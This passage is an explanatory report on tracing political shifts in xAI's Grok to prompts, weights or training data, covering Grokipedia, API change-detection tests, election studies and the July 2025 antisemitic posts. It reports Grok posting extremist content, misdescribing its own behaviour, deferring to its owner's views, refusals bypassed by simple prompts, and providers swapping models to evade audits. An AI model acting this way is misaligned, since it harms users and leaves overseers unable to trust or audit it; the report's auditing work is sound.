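Outside ratings also show a decline in source quality, which makes the finding more credible, since someone who distrusts Wikipedia will not accept its editors' list of reliable sources as a standard. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither, though these are tiny numbers for so large a work. The 1,050 links to people's conversations with Grok are more relevant to the plan to rewrite the training corpus. An early sentence in the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt relies on a chat in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, even though Grok had called the dirt partly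 speculative. A training corpus containing such a claim would present it to the next model as an established fact.

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, assessed Grokipedia in November 2026 for Nieman Lab, which covers journalism. Grokipedia had two articles about him, one of which merged his life with that of a baseball coach of the same name. In the other he counted 32 errors, seven of which seemed to be pure invention. That article has 5,600 words, so it averaged about one error per 175 words. If each error affected only ten words, nearly 6% of the text would be wrong, far more than the 0.1% in the cost estimate. One man's biography is a small sample, though, and obscure people are harder for a model to describe accurately than famous ones.

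*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) also credits Grok with finding details in obscure corners of the internet and adding balance where an article lacks it. Wikipedia's 700-word article about Adair had no errors but left out all criticism of his work. So the part of the plan that adds missing information has some merit, although most of the errors Adair found came with the additions.

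Nothing public shows that the company trained Grok on Grokipedia. Musk has named only coding and engineering data for recent models, and IT之家 adds driving data from Tesla and conversations from X, which his companies supply. Grokipedia is on the open web, so a routine web crawl could have included it without anyone deciding to use it. Its irregular updates do not suggest a central role in training. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) reported in August that the site had not been updated for months, and updates resumed only in late September.

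### The charge of rewriting history

Critics accused Musk of wanting to rewrite history to suit his opinions. The Decoder wrote that with the new training approach, Grok was drifting further towards amplifying political opinions under Musk's direct influence. Prospect compared Grokipedia to the Great Soviet Encyclopedia, which its publishers designed to demonstrate the superiority of socialist culture. Ruwiki, a pro-Russian version of Wikipedia, later used material from a successor to that encyclopedia.

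Musk defends rewriting the corpus by arguing that the existing record is already distorted. He has called Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda" and described Grokipedia's goal as "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". He is right that no developer trains on a neutral record. Every laboratory uses somebody's judgement to filter its corpus, and the public corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text. But that imbalance does not show which statements are false, and Musk has not published a list of errors.

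The Soviet comparison fits the retrained model better than it fits Grokipedia or the rewritten corpus. Wikipedia remains available alongside Grokipedia, and rewriting a private copy of the web deletes nothing from the web itself. But a retrained model would no longer contain the original text. A person who asked Grok about an event would get an answer shaped by the corrected text, with no older edition to compare it with. Grokipedia's adapted articles came with a public log of Grok's edits to Wikipedia's text. A similar log for a random sample of training documents would let people who disagree with Musk see which sentences Grok had removed and decide whether they were errors.

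## Detecting whether the weights have changed

Whether a company fine-tunes a model or pretrains one on a rewritten corpus, it deploys the result by installing new weights on its servers. Users then see different answers, but a new system prompt or different search results could also have produced them. Anyone who wants to confirm a retraining has to rule out these other causes. The prompt is the easiest to check, because xAI has published Grok's system prompts on GitHub since May 2025.

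### What the public prompt record covers

GitHub stores every earlier version of a file with the date of each change, and can show line by line how two versions differ. xAI's page there contains what the company describes as the prompts for its Grok chat assistant and for the @grok bot on X. A user who notices that Grok has become more dismissive of newspapers can check whether its instructions changed that week. Journalists did this in July 2025 without special access, statistics or the company's help. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported the new line about biased media on the morning of 8 July, about two days after xAI added it. A week later, Willison linked to a later edit and quoted the sentence he considered most relevant.

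The record includes only what xAI chooses to publish, and it never included one instruction that the company blamed for that month's extremist posts. Grok also runs under several sets of instructions at once. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* described prompts that had become visible on Grok's website for characters such as a therapist, a doctor and a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist's prompt told the model to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. Someone who tested Grok in that mode without knowing about the prompt could easily mistake its effects for a change in the model.

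No comparable record exists for the weights. The same GitHub page has the weights of Grok-1, from 2024, but no dated series of later models. Such a series would also be much harder to read, because fine-tuning typically changes nearly all of the weights slightly, whereas the purpose of an instruction to assume that the media are biased is clear from its wording. People who have the weights can still learn something by inspecting them, but everyone else has to infer a change from the model's answers.

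### The New York Times study

In September 2025 The New York Times published a study of how xAI's edits had changed Grok's answers. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. Each time, they supplied one of xAI's earlier system prompts, The Decoder reports. This let them recreate the chatbot as it was in May or early July. The study covered thousands of answers, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

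Some answers changed completely. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it could not answer "without neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents, which contradicts the CSIS counts for that period. On 8 July it said the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

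By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the 41 questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage of the Times article that FlowingData quotes. The Decoder writes only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which could be true even if its answers had not moved. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* supports the claim that they moved left and adds that the gap between subject areas grew. It also reports that an update right after the antisemitic posts moved the answers clearly to the left, and that a further change days later moved them back.

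These counts would be modest evidence by themselves. A chatbot rarely gives the same set of answers twice, so nearly every question will show some movement even if nothing has changed. If 22 questions moved right and 14 moved left, the split would be no more uneven than 36 coin tosses would produce about one time in four. Two other findings make chance an unlikely explanation for the Times results. The direction of movement varied by topic, which would not happen with random variation, and on questions such as the number of genders, the chatbot reversed its answer.

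Nobody at xAI is likely to have wanted Grok's leftward movement on social issues. An instruction to distrust the media or to be politically incorrect does not specify a position on abortion, so the model's weights determine how the instruction affects its answers on each subject. The Times took the result as a sign that Musk's ability to alter Grok's behaviour is limited.

The reporters varied the instructions and used the same API for all of them, so the differences between the May and July answers come from the wording of the instructions, provided that the model behind the API stayed the same. For the same reason, the study cannot show that retraining shifted Grok's politics. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, between two of the prompts, so some people who used Grok on 11 July had new weights as well as new instructions. Replaying old prompts does not capture the effect of the new weights,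 or of the posts and web pages Grok retrieved at the time.

Here & Now retells another case from the study that suggests a change to the prompt. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Musk disliked this answer and promised to fix it by morning. The new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his. One night is far too short for a new pretraining run and very short even for fine-tuning followed by tests.

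The Times also put the 41 questions to "Unprompted Grok", its name for a business version that lacks these instructions. The answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public Grok came from deliberate editorial choices. That is a fair reading for the summer of 2025, and it suggests that Musk's complaint about a left-leaning model was exaggerated by then, at least on these questions. Someone could also use these answers as a baseline by putting the same questions to a later Grok without a prompt, which would mostly test its weights, and comparing the results.

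### Testing old and new weights under both prompts

A complete test separates the effect of the weights from that of the system prompt by running both the old and the new model under both the old and the new prompt. The tester switches off web search so that the day's news can't affect the answers, and keeps everything else the same, including the wording of the questions and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. A grader then marks each answer as right-leaning or left-leaning without knowing which model and prompt produced it.

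The figures in this table are invented. They give the percentage of right-leaning answers in three situations that would look similar from outside.

| Condition | Only the prompt matters | Only the weights matter | New weights follow the prompt more closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights, old prompt | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Old weights, new prompt | 52 | 40 | 46 |
| New weights, old prompt | 40 | 52 | 40 |
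| New weights, new prompt | 52 | 52 | 52 |

The public sees only the change from the top row to the bottom row, which is 12 points in every column. In the first column, the whole change comes from an edit to the instructions, so an owner who announced a successful retraining would be wrong about the cause. In the second, the whole change comes from the retraining. In the third, the retraining did not change the model's politics but made it more responsive to instructions, so the same sentence in the prompt has twice the effect. The third case is realistic for Grok, since xAI found that Grok 4.20 followed system prompts better than its predecessors.

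How large a difference has to be before it means anything depends on the number of answers. Take the 41 NORC questions and ask each of them 20 times per condition, which gives 820 answers per condition and 3,280 in all. The random error is largest when answers split evenly between left and right. In that case, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

√(0.25 / 820 + 0.25 / 820) ≈ 0.025

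or about 2.5 percentage points. Chance alone would keep the measured difference within about 5 points of the true one in 95% of such tests. A shift of 12 points would be clear evidence, while a shift of 3 points would not. To separate the third column of the table from the first, the tester has to compare two differences with each other, which involves all four conditions and raises the standard error to about 3.5 points. The 6-point gap in the example would then be suggestive but no more, and asking each question 40 times would be a sensible precaution.

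Single questions are much noisier. With 20 answers in each of two conditions, the standard error for one question is

√(0.25 / 20 + 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.16

so about seven of the 20 answers have to switch sides before the change passes the usual 5% test. That test raises a false alarm one time in 20, and with 41 questions about two (41 × 0.05) would look changed even if the weights were identical. The probability of at least one false alarm is about 88%. A headline that Grok had changed its mind on gun control, picked from a list of 41 questions after the fact, could easily rest on one of them. A tester who wants to make claims about individual questions can divide the 5% by 41, and would then require about 11 of the 20 answers to switch.

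Asking each question more often does not make the set of questions more representative. If retraining moved some answers by 30 points and others not at all, a different set of 41 questions would give a different average. With a typical spread of 20 points between questions, generalizing from these 41 to American politics adds an uncertainty of about 3 points (20 / √41), however often the tester asks each one.

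It also helps to run one of the conditions twice and measure how much the answers differ. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) did this to study ChatGPT's memory, the feature that lets the chatbot use what it has learned about a person in earlier conversations. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, 160 users in five states put the same election questions to their own accounts twice with memory on and twice with it off. The researchers could then compare the difference between the two settings with the difference between identical runs, so that they didn't count ordinary variation as an effect of memory.

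xAI can run the four-condition test at any time, because it has the old weights and every prompt it ever used. Outsiders can run it only while the API offers both models. They also depend on the published prompts being the real ones.

### Statistical tests for a changed model

A simpler question is whether the model behind an API has changed at all. Companies sometimes replace a model without changing its name, and researchers have developed tests that can detect this from the outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely tokens. Some APIs return these numbers on request, and at the time xAI's did so for all of its available models.

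The numbers fluctuate a little between identical requests, because servers process many users' requests together and on different chips. The test therefore averages several replies from each date and computes

S = average over tokens of | mean log probability on date 1 − mean log probability on date 2 |

If three tokens averaged −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 in June and −0.22, −2.30 and −3.41 in July, the differences would be 0.02, 0.20 and 0.09, and S would be about 0.10. To check whether that is unusual, the program mixes the June and July replies, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes S, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the program reports a change.

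This method is sensitive enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers monitored 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found likely changes at rates such as 2.2 a year per endpoint at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes, so alarms are fairly common. The hardest changes to detect were those made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights.

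Many APIs do not return probabilities. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for inputs on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two next tokens. They send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one reply. On most commercial APIs, this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

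*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−d / T))

where *d* is the gap between their scores and *T* is the temperature. Suppose that a slight change to the weights moves *d* from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, *P* rises from 50% to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, and an input that used to give two different replies now gives only one. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints with 78 models.

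Two other tests compare an API with a trusted copy of the model it claims to run. *API-TAIL* describes one, the rank-based test, in which the tester generates 100 reference answers to each question on the trusted copy and checks where the API's answer ranks among them. If the API runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that this test worked better than two alternatives at detecting a complete replacement among five open models.

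Honest companies also vary their settings and add default prompts, which changes the text without changing the weights. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a program that accounts for this. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, and adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, as a new temperature or default prompt would. It then counts the answers that remain far too surprising. On 26 honest endpoints, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, it usually caught providers that used another model for only a tenth of them.

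In one of the realistic settings, the test almost always failed to detect answers from the previous release of the Qwen model, which was the same size as the current one, even when they made up a quarter of the total. An older and a newer release from one company are the nearest equivalent to Grok before and after a retraining. A complete swap would be easier to detect than a partial one, but failing to detect a change with such a test does not prove that nothing changed.

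| Method | What the tester needs | Cost or performance | Can an outsider use it on Grok? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking probabilities | An API that returns them | $0.14 a year for hourly checks, at GPT-4.1 prices | Yes, as long as the company returns them |
| Undecided inputs | Only the text of the replies | About a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods | Probably, if the API allows a very low temperature |
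| Rank-based test | The claimed model's weights | No detection of a 10% swap in *API-TAIL*'s comparison | Not without the weights |
| *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's weights | Less than $0.16 in API charges for 200 requests | Not without the weights |

None of these tests reveals a model's politics. The reply to the letter "x" has no political content, and it changes because almost any training affects all the weights. Fine-tuning on film reviews would change it just as fine-tuning on conservative essays would. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate changes to the weights from changes to the prompt, the software or the chips, because all of them matter to someone who relies on the API. The size of the signal does not indicate the size of a political change either, because a developer could reverse a model's answers on immigration with a small amount of training that barely alters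 its reply to "x".

The tests are more useful for checking dates. If Musk announces that Grok has just been retrained, and hourly monitoring shows no change in the API model that week, then either the update went to a different product or it did not involve the weights. If the tests detect a change on a day when neither the published prompt nor the model's name has changed, xAI should explain what changed. A tester who asks the 41 political questions every week could then compare the last answers before the change with the first ones after it. This monitoring would have missed the stray instructions of 7 July 2025, however, because xAI had attached them to the version of Grok on X, and the tests cover only the API.

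### Versions, products and test questions

Before-and-after comparisons often fail because the earlier model is no longer available. Developers release new models every few months and withdraw old ones, so two studies a month apart may describe different software under the same name. In September 2026, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) tested Grok 4.3, then the default consumer version. Convovo's election test in October used Grok 4.7 through the API. The questions also differed, so nobody can attribute a difference between their findings to training.

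Outsiders can prepare for an announced change by recording a model's answers beforehand. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) followed leading models through the presidential campaign. According to Tech Brew (2025), a dozen models answered 12,000 election questions almost daily from July until the vote, producing more than 16 million responses. An archive like this shows what a model answered on a given day, but not how it would have answered new questions or the same questions under a different prompt. Testing either requires access to the old weights, which only the company has once it withdraws the model from its API.

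The product matters as much as the version, because prompts, search tools and safeguards can differ between products. Comparing last year's replies on X with this year's replies from the API therefore changes at least two things at once. The API is the best choice for testing the weights because it accepts the tester's own system prompt. The app and the X account are better for finding out what the public reads.

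In apps, the user's account can also affect the answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party when memory was on, though the average shift was only 0.10 standard deviations and the findings are preliminary. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The difference seemed to be in what the answers emphasised. The study did not include Grok, but a tester who uses the app should still open a new account and switch off any memory. Otherwise a conservative journalist and a liberal one could report opposite changes in the same week.

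Asking a chatbot what has changed cannot replace testing it. In July 2025, Grok 4 was consulting Musk's posts before answering some political questions, such as one about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The news agency AFP reported that Grok denied that its programming included an instruction to do so. The denial may have been correct, since nobody has found such an instruction, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know what the model did. These searches are another reason to keep retrieval off during testing, because a new post by Musk could change the answer even if the weights stayed the same.

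A model may also recognise the test. Well-known political questionnaires are all over the web, often with commentary on what each answer reveals, so a model may have learned how a balanced respondent fills them in. A developer may also have trained the model on the questions, as Rozado did with RightWingGPT. Testers can guard against this by writing new questions on the same issues and keeping them private. If the new Grok looks more conservative on the published questions but not on the private ones, the retraining has probably changed little beyond its answers to the test.

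Companies can interfere with tests more directly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that detect test questions and answer them with a different model, or mix answers from two models to make the substitution harder to detect. An hourly request for one token after the letter "x" would be very easy to spot. There is no sign that xAI has done any of this. Still, testers should mix political tests that matter to the company's reputation with ordinary requests and send them from several accounts.

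### The Convovo and Cornell election test

The October 2026 election test by Tapan Parikh's studio Convovo shows how hard it is to trace a political lean to a model's weights. Its headline result was that Grok picked Republicans and GPT picked Democrats, but Convovo's own report and data support a more limited conclusion than a general claim about the two models. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) goes through the report and data in detail.

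On 21 October, the team asked both models about each of 479 races three times. The question gave only the name of the race, so the models had to find out who was running. The 92% and 97% refer only to answers that named a Democrat or a Republican.

| Result | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican candidate | 952 | 29 |
| Democratic candidate | 86 | 1,082 |
| Other candidates | 24 | 13 |
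| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| All answers with search on | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Races refused all three times with search off and names given | 441 of 479 | 43 of 479 |

Grok refused about a quarter of the time and recommended a Republican in 66% of all its answers, so it still had a very strong preference when it made a choice. It is unclear where that preference came from, because when the team switched off the search and supplied the candidates' names and parties (last row), Grok declined to choose in 92% of races, while GPT still chose in most of them. *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (Antipov, 2026) reports a smaller trial of 30 races, which the team ran at the request of the news site TechCrunch. In that trial, GPT picked the Democrat 24 times and the Republican once, while Grok refused 27 times and picked the Democrat in the other three races.

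In Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Parikh interprets the results to mean that GPT's decision is already largely in its weights, whereas Grok's depends mainly on its search terms and sources. The evidence for GPT is good, because its lean persisted without the web. The evidence for Grok is weaker, because a refusal hides any preference the model might have, and three Democratic picks are too few to reveal one. The second run also changed both the search and the list of names, so either change could in principle have caused the refusals.

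Search and weights are not fully separate causes, because what Grok looks up depends on its weights as well as on any instructions it has received. Convovo let Grok write its own search terms, and it searched for immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT more often searched for health care and abortion. The results of Grok's searches included partisan material. Besides the sources already mentioned, 23% of its answers drew on the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group. Retraining could therefore change Grok's recommendations by changing which issues it searches for, even if its answers with search turned off stayed the same.

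The wording of the question matters too. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models a simple, open question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days before the vote, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Grok used The New York Times more than any other news outlet. This makes it unlikely that Grok reads only conservative sources, but it doesn't contradict Convovo, because a voter guide is not a news outlet and Convovo covered hundreds of other races. Asking for a single name may lead the model to pages that endorse candidates, while asking about the race in general may lead it to news reports. A tester who asked the old and new versions of a model different questions could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of training.

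Outsiders also cannot see all the text that Grok receives. Convovo supplied no system prompt of its own, yet each request to Grok contained about 1,240 more tokens (roughly 900 English words) than the team had sent, and the team could neither read nor remove them. The extra tokens could be political instructions, or they could just as well be a technical description of the search tool, which developers commonly insert so that a model knows how to use it. Parikh thinks hidden instructions are possible, but their origin and effect are unknown. If "Unprompted Grok" also received such text in 2025, the Times did not measure the weights alone either.

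The results differed again in the apps, where both ChatGPT and Grok refused the question. Parikh told reporters that simple prompts got past these refusals and produced recommendations much like those from the API. So the refusals seem to hide the preference without removing it, at least when search is available.

A follow-up could hold most of this constant. The tester would collect a fixed set of web pages on each race, half from sources that conservatives trust and half from sources that liberals trust. Grok 4.7 and its successor would then receive the same pages as part of the question, with search turned off. Any difference in their answers would come from the weights or the hidden text. The API's bill offers a little evidence about the hidden text, because it counts every token the model reads. If the count rose from 1,240 to 1,500 between the two versions, the company would have changed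 more than the weights. An unchanged count would not rule out a change to the hidden text, because a few different words can reverse an instruction without making it longer.

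## Tracing a change to its cause and to a decision

Tests can show that a chatbot's answers have changed, but not why. To hold anyone responsible, an investigator has to find the input that caused the new behaviour and then the person who chose it. If the input was an edit to the system prompt, one record can identify both. GitHub shows the new sentence and the day it appeared, and a company's internal records normally show who wrote it and who approved it.

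A change to the weights leaves no such line. Web text, tutors' examples, thousands of ratings, a reward model's scores and the output of earlier models all adjust the same weights over several training runs. xAI's engineers might know only that answers about immigration shifted between one checkpoint and the next. Responsibility is also spread out, because hundreds of tutors can each give defensible ratings that together produce a political lean nobody chose.

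### The antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025

Grok's extremist posts on X in July 2025 show how hard it is to trace a chatbot's behavior to its cause, even when the company offers an explanation. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok answered with an antisemitic catchphrase about the surname. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with such hatred, it named Adolf Hitler and, as Czopek documents, then recommended measures from the Holocaust. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler", from a video game.

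Many people blamed the published prompt, because xAI had added the line about politically incorrect claims two days earlier and deleted it that day. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that a change in training was more likely, though nobody outside xAI could be sure without the training data. The AI blogger Zvi, in *No, Grok, No*, was confident that the same line would not have caused such an outburst in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Neither had tested this. Grok 4's prompt contained almost the same sentence on 11 July without a comparable outburst. This also suggests that the line was not the cause, but Grok 4 was a newer model and may have reacted to it differently.

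In a post that Zvi quotes, Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, said the same edit had also removed lines that told Grok to be careful with X posts and search results. A bot that treats X posts as reliable will repeat some of the extremism it finds there.

Walls also suspected that the model's weights had changed. He thought, from Musk's posts, that xAI had been fine-tuning the model, and Read reports Walls's idea that the bot on X was already running Grok 4 before its launch on 9 July. The evidence was a reply about Jeffrey Epstein that Grok wrote in the first person as if it were Musk, which resembled Grok 4's later tendency to focus unusually on Musk's opinions. Tangermann, in *Elon Boasts of Grok’s Incredible Cognitive Power*, cites a report by the news site The Information, in which an anonymous person who had worked closely with Grok models thought the underlying model was probably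 sound, but that the new version on X seemed to lack some basic controls that developers usually add after pretraining.

The private Grok app gave normal answers throughout, according to all the reports Zvi had seen. The weights can explain why the bot on X answered differently only if it used different weights from the app, as it would if xAI had connected a newer version to X. xAI could have settled this by naming the version, but it did not do so in its public explanation.

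Finally, users may have manipulated the bot. People were certainly baiting it, and a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show the full prompt. But Grok also produced some of the Nazi references without any such prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

### What Musk and xAI said

Between 8 and 12 July, Musk and xAI gave explanations that pointed to four different parts of the system. On the evening of the posts, the company wrote that it was "training only truth-seeking" and could quickly update the model "where training could be improved", which suggests a fault in the weights. The next day Musk blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

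In a detailed account published late on Friday 11 July, xAI (2025) blamed "a code path upstream of the @grok bot". Upstream code runs before the model and assembles the text the model reads. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to this code began appending eleven old instructions. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. the next day, after 16 hours. Its engineers then performed ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the bad replies stopped.

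Through ablations, xAI identified three lines in the prompt. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI said that together the lines led Grok to continue any hate speech already in a thread. Two of the three don't mention politics, so a reviewer searching the prompt for political wording would have missed them.

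The statement describes the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". This is accurate if it means that the trouble started and stopped without a change to the weights, but the weights could still have contributed. In an invented example, Grok praises Hitler in 1 of every 100,000 replies without the stray lines and 200 with them, while another company's model does so in 1 without them and 2 with them. Either deleting the lines or keeping them and switching to the other model would remove nearly all of the bad replies. The lines and the weights would each be a cause, and any percentage split of the blame between them would be arbitrary.

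Maginative (2025) reproduces a post of 12 July in which Musk blamed the weights, complaining of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He said that V7, the next foundation model, would be much better. His explanation and xAI's can both be true, because the instructions could have triggered Grok's reaction while the training text made that reaction so bad.

| Claim | Made by | What outsiders could check |
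|---|---|---|
| Training needs improvement | xAI, 8 July | Nothing, because the training data and ratings are private |
| Grok was too compliant with users | Musk, 9 July | The visible text of surviving posts and screenshots, but not hidden instructions |
| Stray instructions reached the bot for 16 hours | xAI, 11 July | The times of public posts; the instruction about offending people is missing from GitHub's history |
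| Three lines caused the behaviour | xAI, 11 July | A partial repeat of the ablations through the API |
| No other service was affected | xAI, 11 July | Users' reports about the private app, which agree |
| The foundation model contains too much "garbage" | Musk, 12 July | Nothing, because the corpus is private |

The ablations would be worth repeating, because xAI printed all eleven lines and the API accepts a tester's own system prompt. The tester would send the same hostile threads to Grok with and without each line and count the extremist replies. More such replies with a line included would support xAI's account. Finding no difference would be hard to interpret, since the version behind the API might not be the one that ran on X.

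xAI's explanation also may not cover everything that went wrong that week. Before the worst posts, in the order in which Zvi tells the story, Grok told a user that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood and influence films with "subversive" themes. If it wrote this before 11 p.m. on 7 July, the stray instructions cannot have caused it, and the deliberate edit of 6 July becomes the better suspect. Later coverage has blurred the two edits. In 2026 Gizmodo traced the antisemitic posts to an update against what Musk had called a "center-left bias", without the accident that xAI described.

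The statement does not name whoever made the update or wrote the old instructions, or give the reason for shelving them. 80,000 Hours says an engineer reattached the instructions by accident, which would explain how they reached the bot but not why they existed. Someone at the company had once decided that Grok should not mind offending people. There is much better evidence about the decision behind the 6 July edit, because the new line about media bias repeats a complaint Musk had made publicly three weeks earlier.

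### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

A few days later, users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's views before answering some questions, a behavior that no known instruction explained. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, a blog post of 11 July, describes asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". The data scientist Jeremy Howard had asked a similar question and counted 64 citations in the reply, 54 of them about Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that others saw such searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but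 not for one about the best type of mango.

Willison looked for an instruction to consult Musk's views and found none. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which told it to search for sources that represent all sides, and the description of its search tool did not mention Musk either. His best guess was that the model can identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so it looks up Musk's view when someone asks for its own. When he made a small change and asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. Another user's Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

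Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, gave Fast Company Middle East a similar explanation. She thought the model probably read "Who do you support?" as a question about xAI's leadership. xAI's explanation of 15 July matches both.

Training could have taught Grok to search for Musk's posts without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for looking up information it lacks, and a question about its own opinion resembles any other question that calls for a search. The pretraining text also contains many articles that present Grok as Musk's creation and even as his likeness. Together, these could produce the habit even if no tutor ever wrote an example of it.

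Alternatively, raters or a reward model may have preferred answers that matched Musk's views. This fits the evidence less well, because a model trained directly on his opinions would be less likely to search for them. A tester could compare the two explanations by stating in Grok 4's system prompt that a different company had built it. If Grok 4 then searched for the opinions of that company's chief executive, the habit would apply to owners in general rather than to Musk in particular.

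xAI promised a fix to the model, but the changes it published were to the prompt. Besides the instruction to rely on independent analysis, Willison (2025) found an edit for questions about Grok's identity, which told the model not to trust outside sources on the subject and to avoid searching at all. The origin of these sentences is easy to establish. The origin of the habit remains a plausible reconstruction, even though the model displayed its reasoning, because displayed reasoning is more text that the model generates and may leave out what actually drove the answer.

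### Tracing behaviour to training examples

A developer can investigate further because it has the training data. The most direct experiment is to remove some suspected examples, train again and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is practical for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand answers. For a pretraining corpus, testing each set of suspected examples would take weeks or months, so researchers try to estimate the result without retraining.

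The best-known estimates are influence functions. For a training example *z* and an answer *a* that needs explaining, the usual form is

influence of *z* on *a* ≈ g(*a*) · H⁻¹ g(*z*)

Here g is the gradient, a list of how much a small change to each weight would affect the model's loss on the text. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. H corrects for how the weights interact. A large positive value means that training on *z* made *a* more likely.

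Suppose a model has only two weights and we ignore H. If the gradient is (2, 1) for a hostile reply and (1, 1) for an old forum post, the post's influence on the reply is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. For a recipe with the gradient (1, −2), the influence is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. This makes the forum post, but not the recipe, a possible cause of the reply. For a model with 1.5 trillion weights, like the V9 that xAI trained in 2026, each gradient has 1.5 trillion entries and H has more than 2 × 10²⁴, so every practical method relies on approximations. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) avoids part of the problem by using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of all its weights.

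*Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether influence functions find the right examples. It compared a model trained with a set of examples that had a particular property to one trained without them, which confirmed that the property came from that set. The examples with the highest influence scores were relevant on average but did not always have the property, and the results varied with the behaviour, the size of the model and the approximation. An engineer who used the method on Grok's remark about Jewish surnames might therefore get harmless posts about surnames, or posts with the same sarcastic rhythm, and miss the ones that led Grok to express contempt.

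*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) addresses this weakness. It argues that starting from a single answer favours training examples with similar wording over those with similar meaning. Its method starts instead from a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as hostility, and looks for the training examples that strengthened it. On tests that included emergent misalignment and real post-training data, the method performed about as well as classical influence functions while using much less computation.

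Attribution methods can disagree about the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. A company that wanted to blame newspapers for its chatbot's politics could try several methods and publish the results that ranked newspaper articles highest. Choosing the method in advance or retraining the model without those articles would prevent this.

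### Comparing the model before and after

When the training data is missing or too large to search, an investigator can compare the old and new weights, an approach known as model diffing. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs both models on ordinary web text and compares the scores that they give to each possible next token *v* after a passage *x*:

Δ(*v*, *x*) = new model's score − old model's score

The program then combines the differences over many passages and ranks the tokens. If fine-tuning had raised the score of "woke" by an average of 1.5 in passages about cooking and football, its odds relative to a word with an unchanged score would be about 4.5 times as high (e^1.5). The ranked list would reveal the subject of the training, even to an investigator who had never seen the examples.

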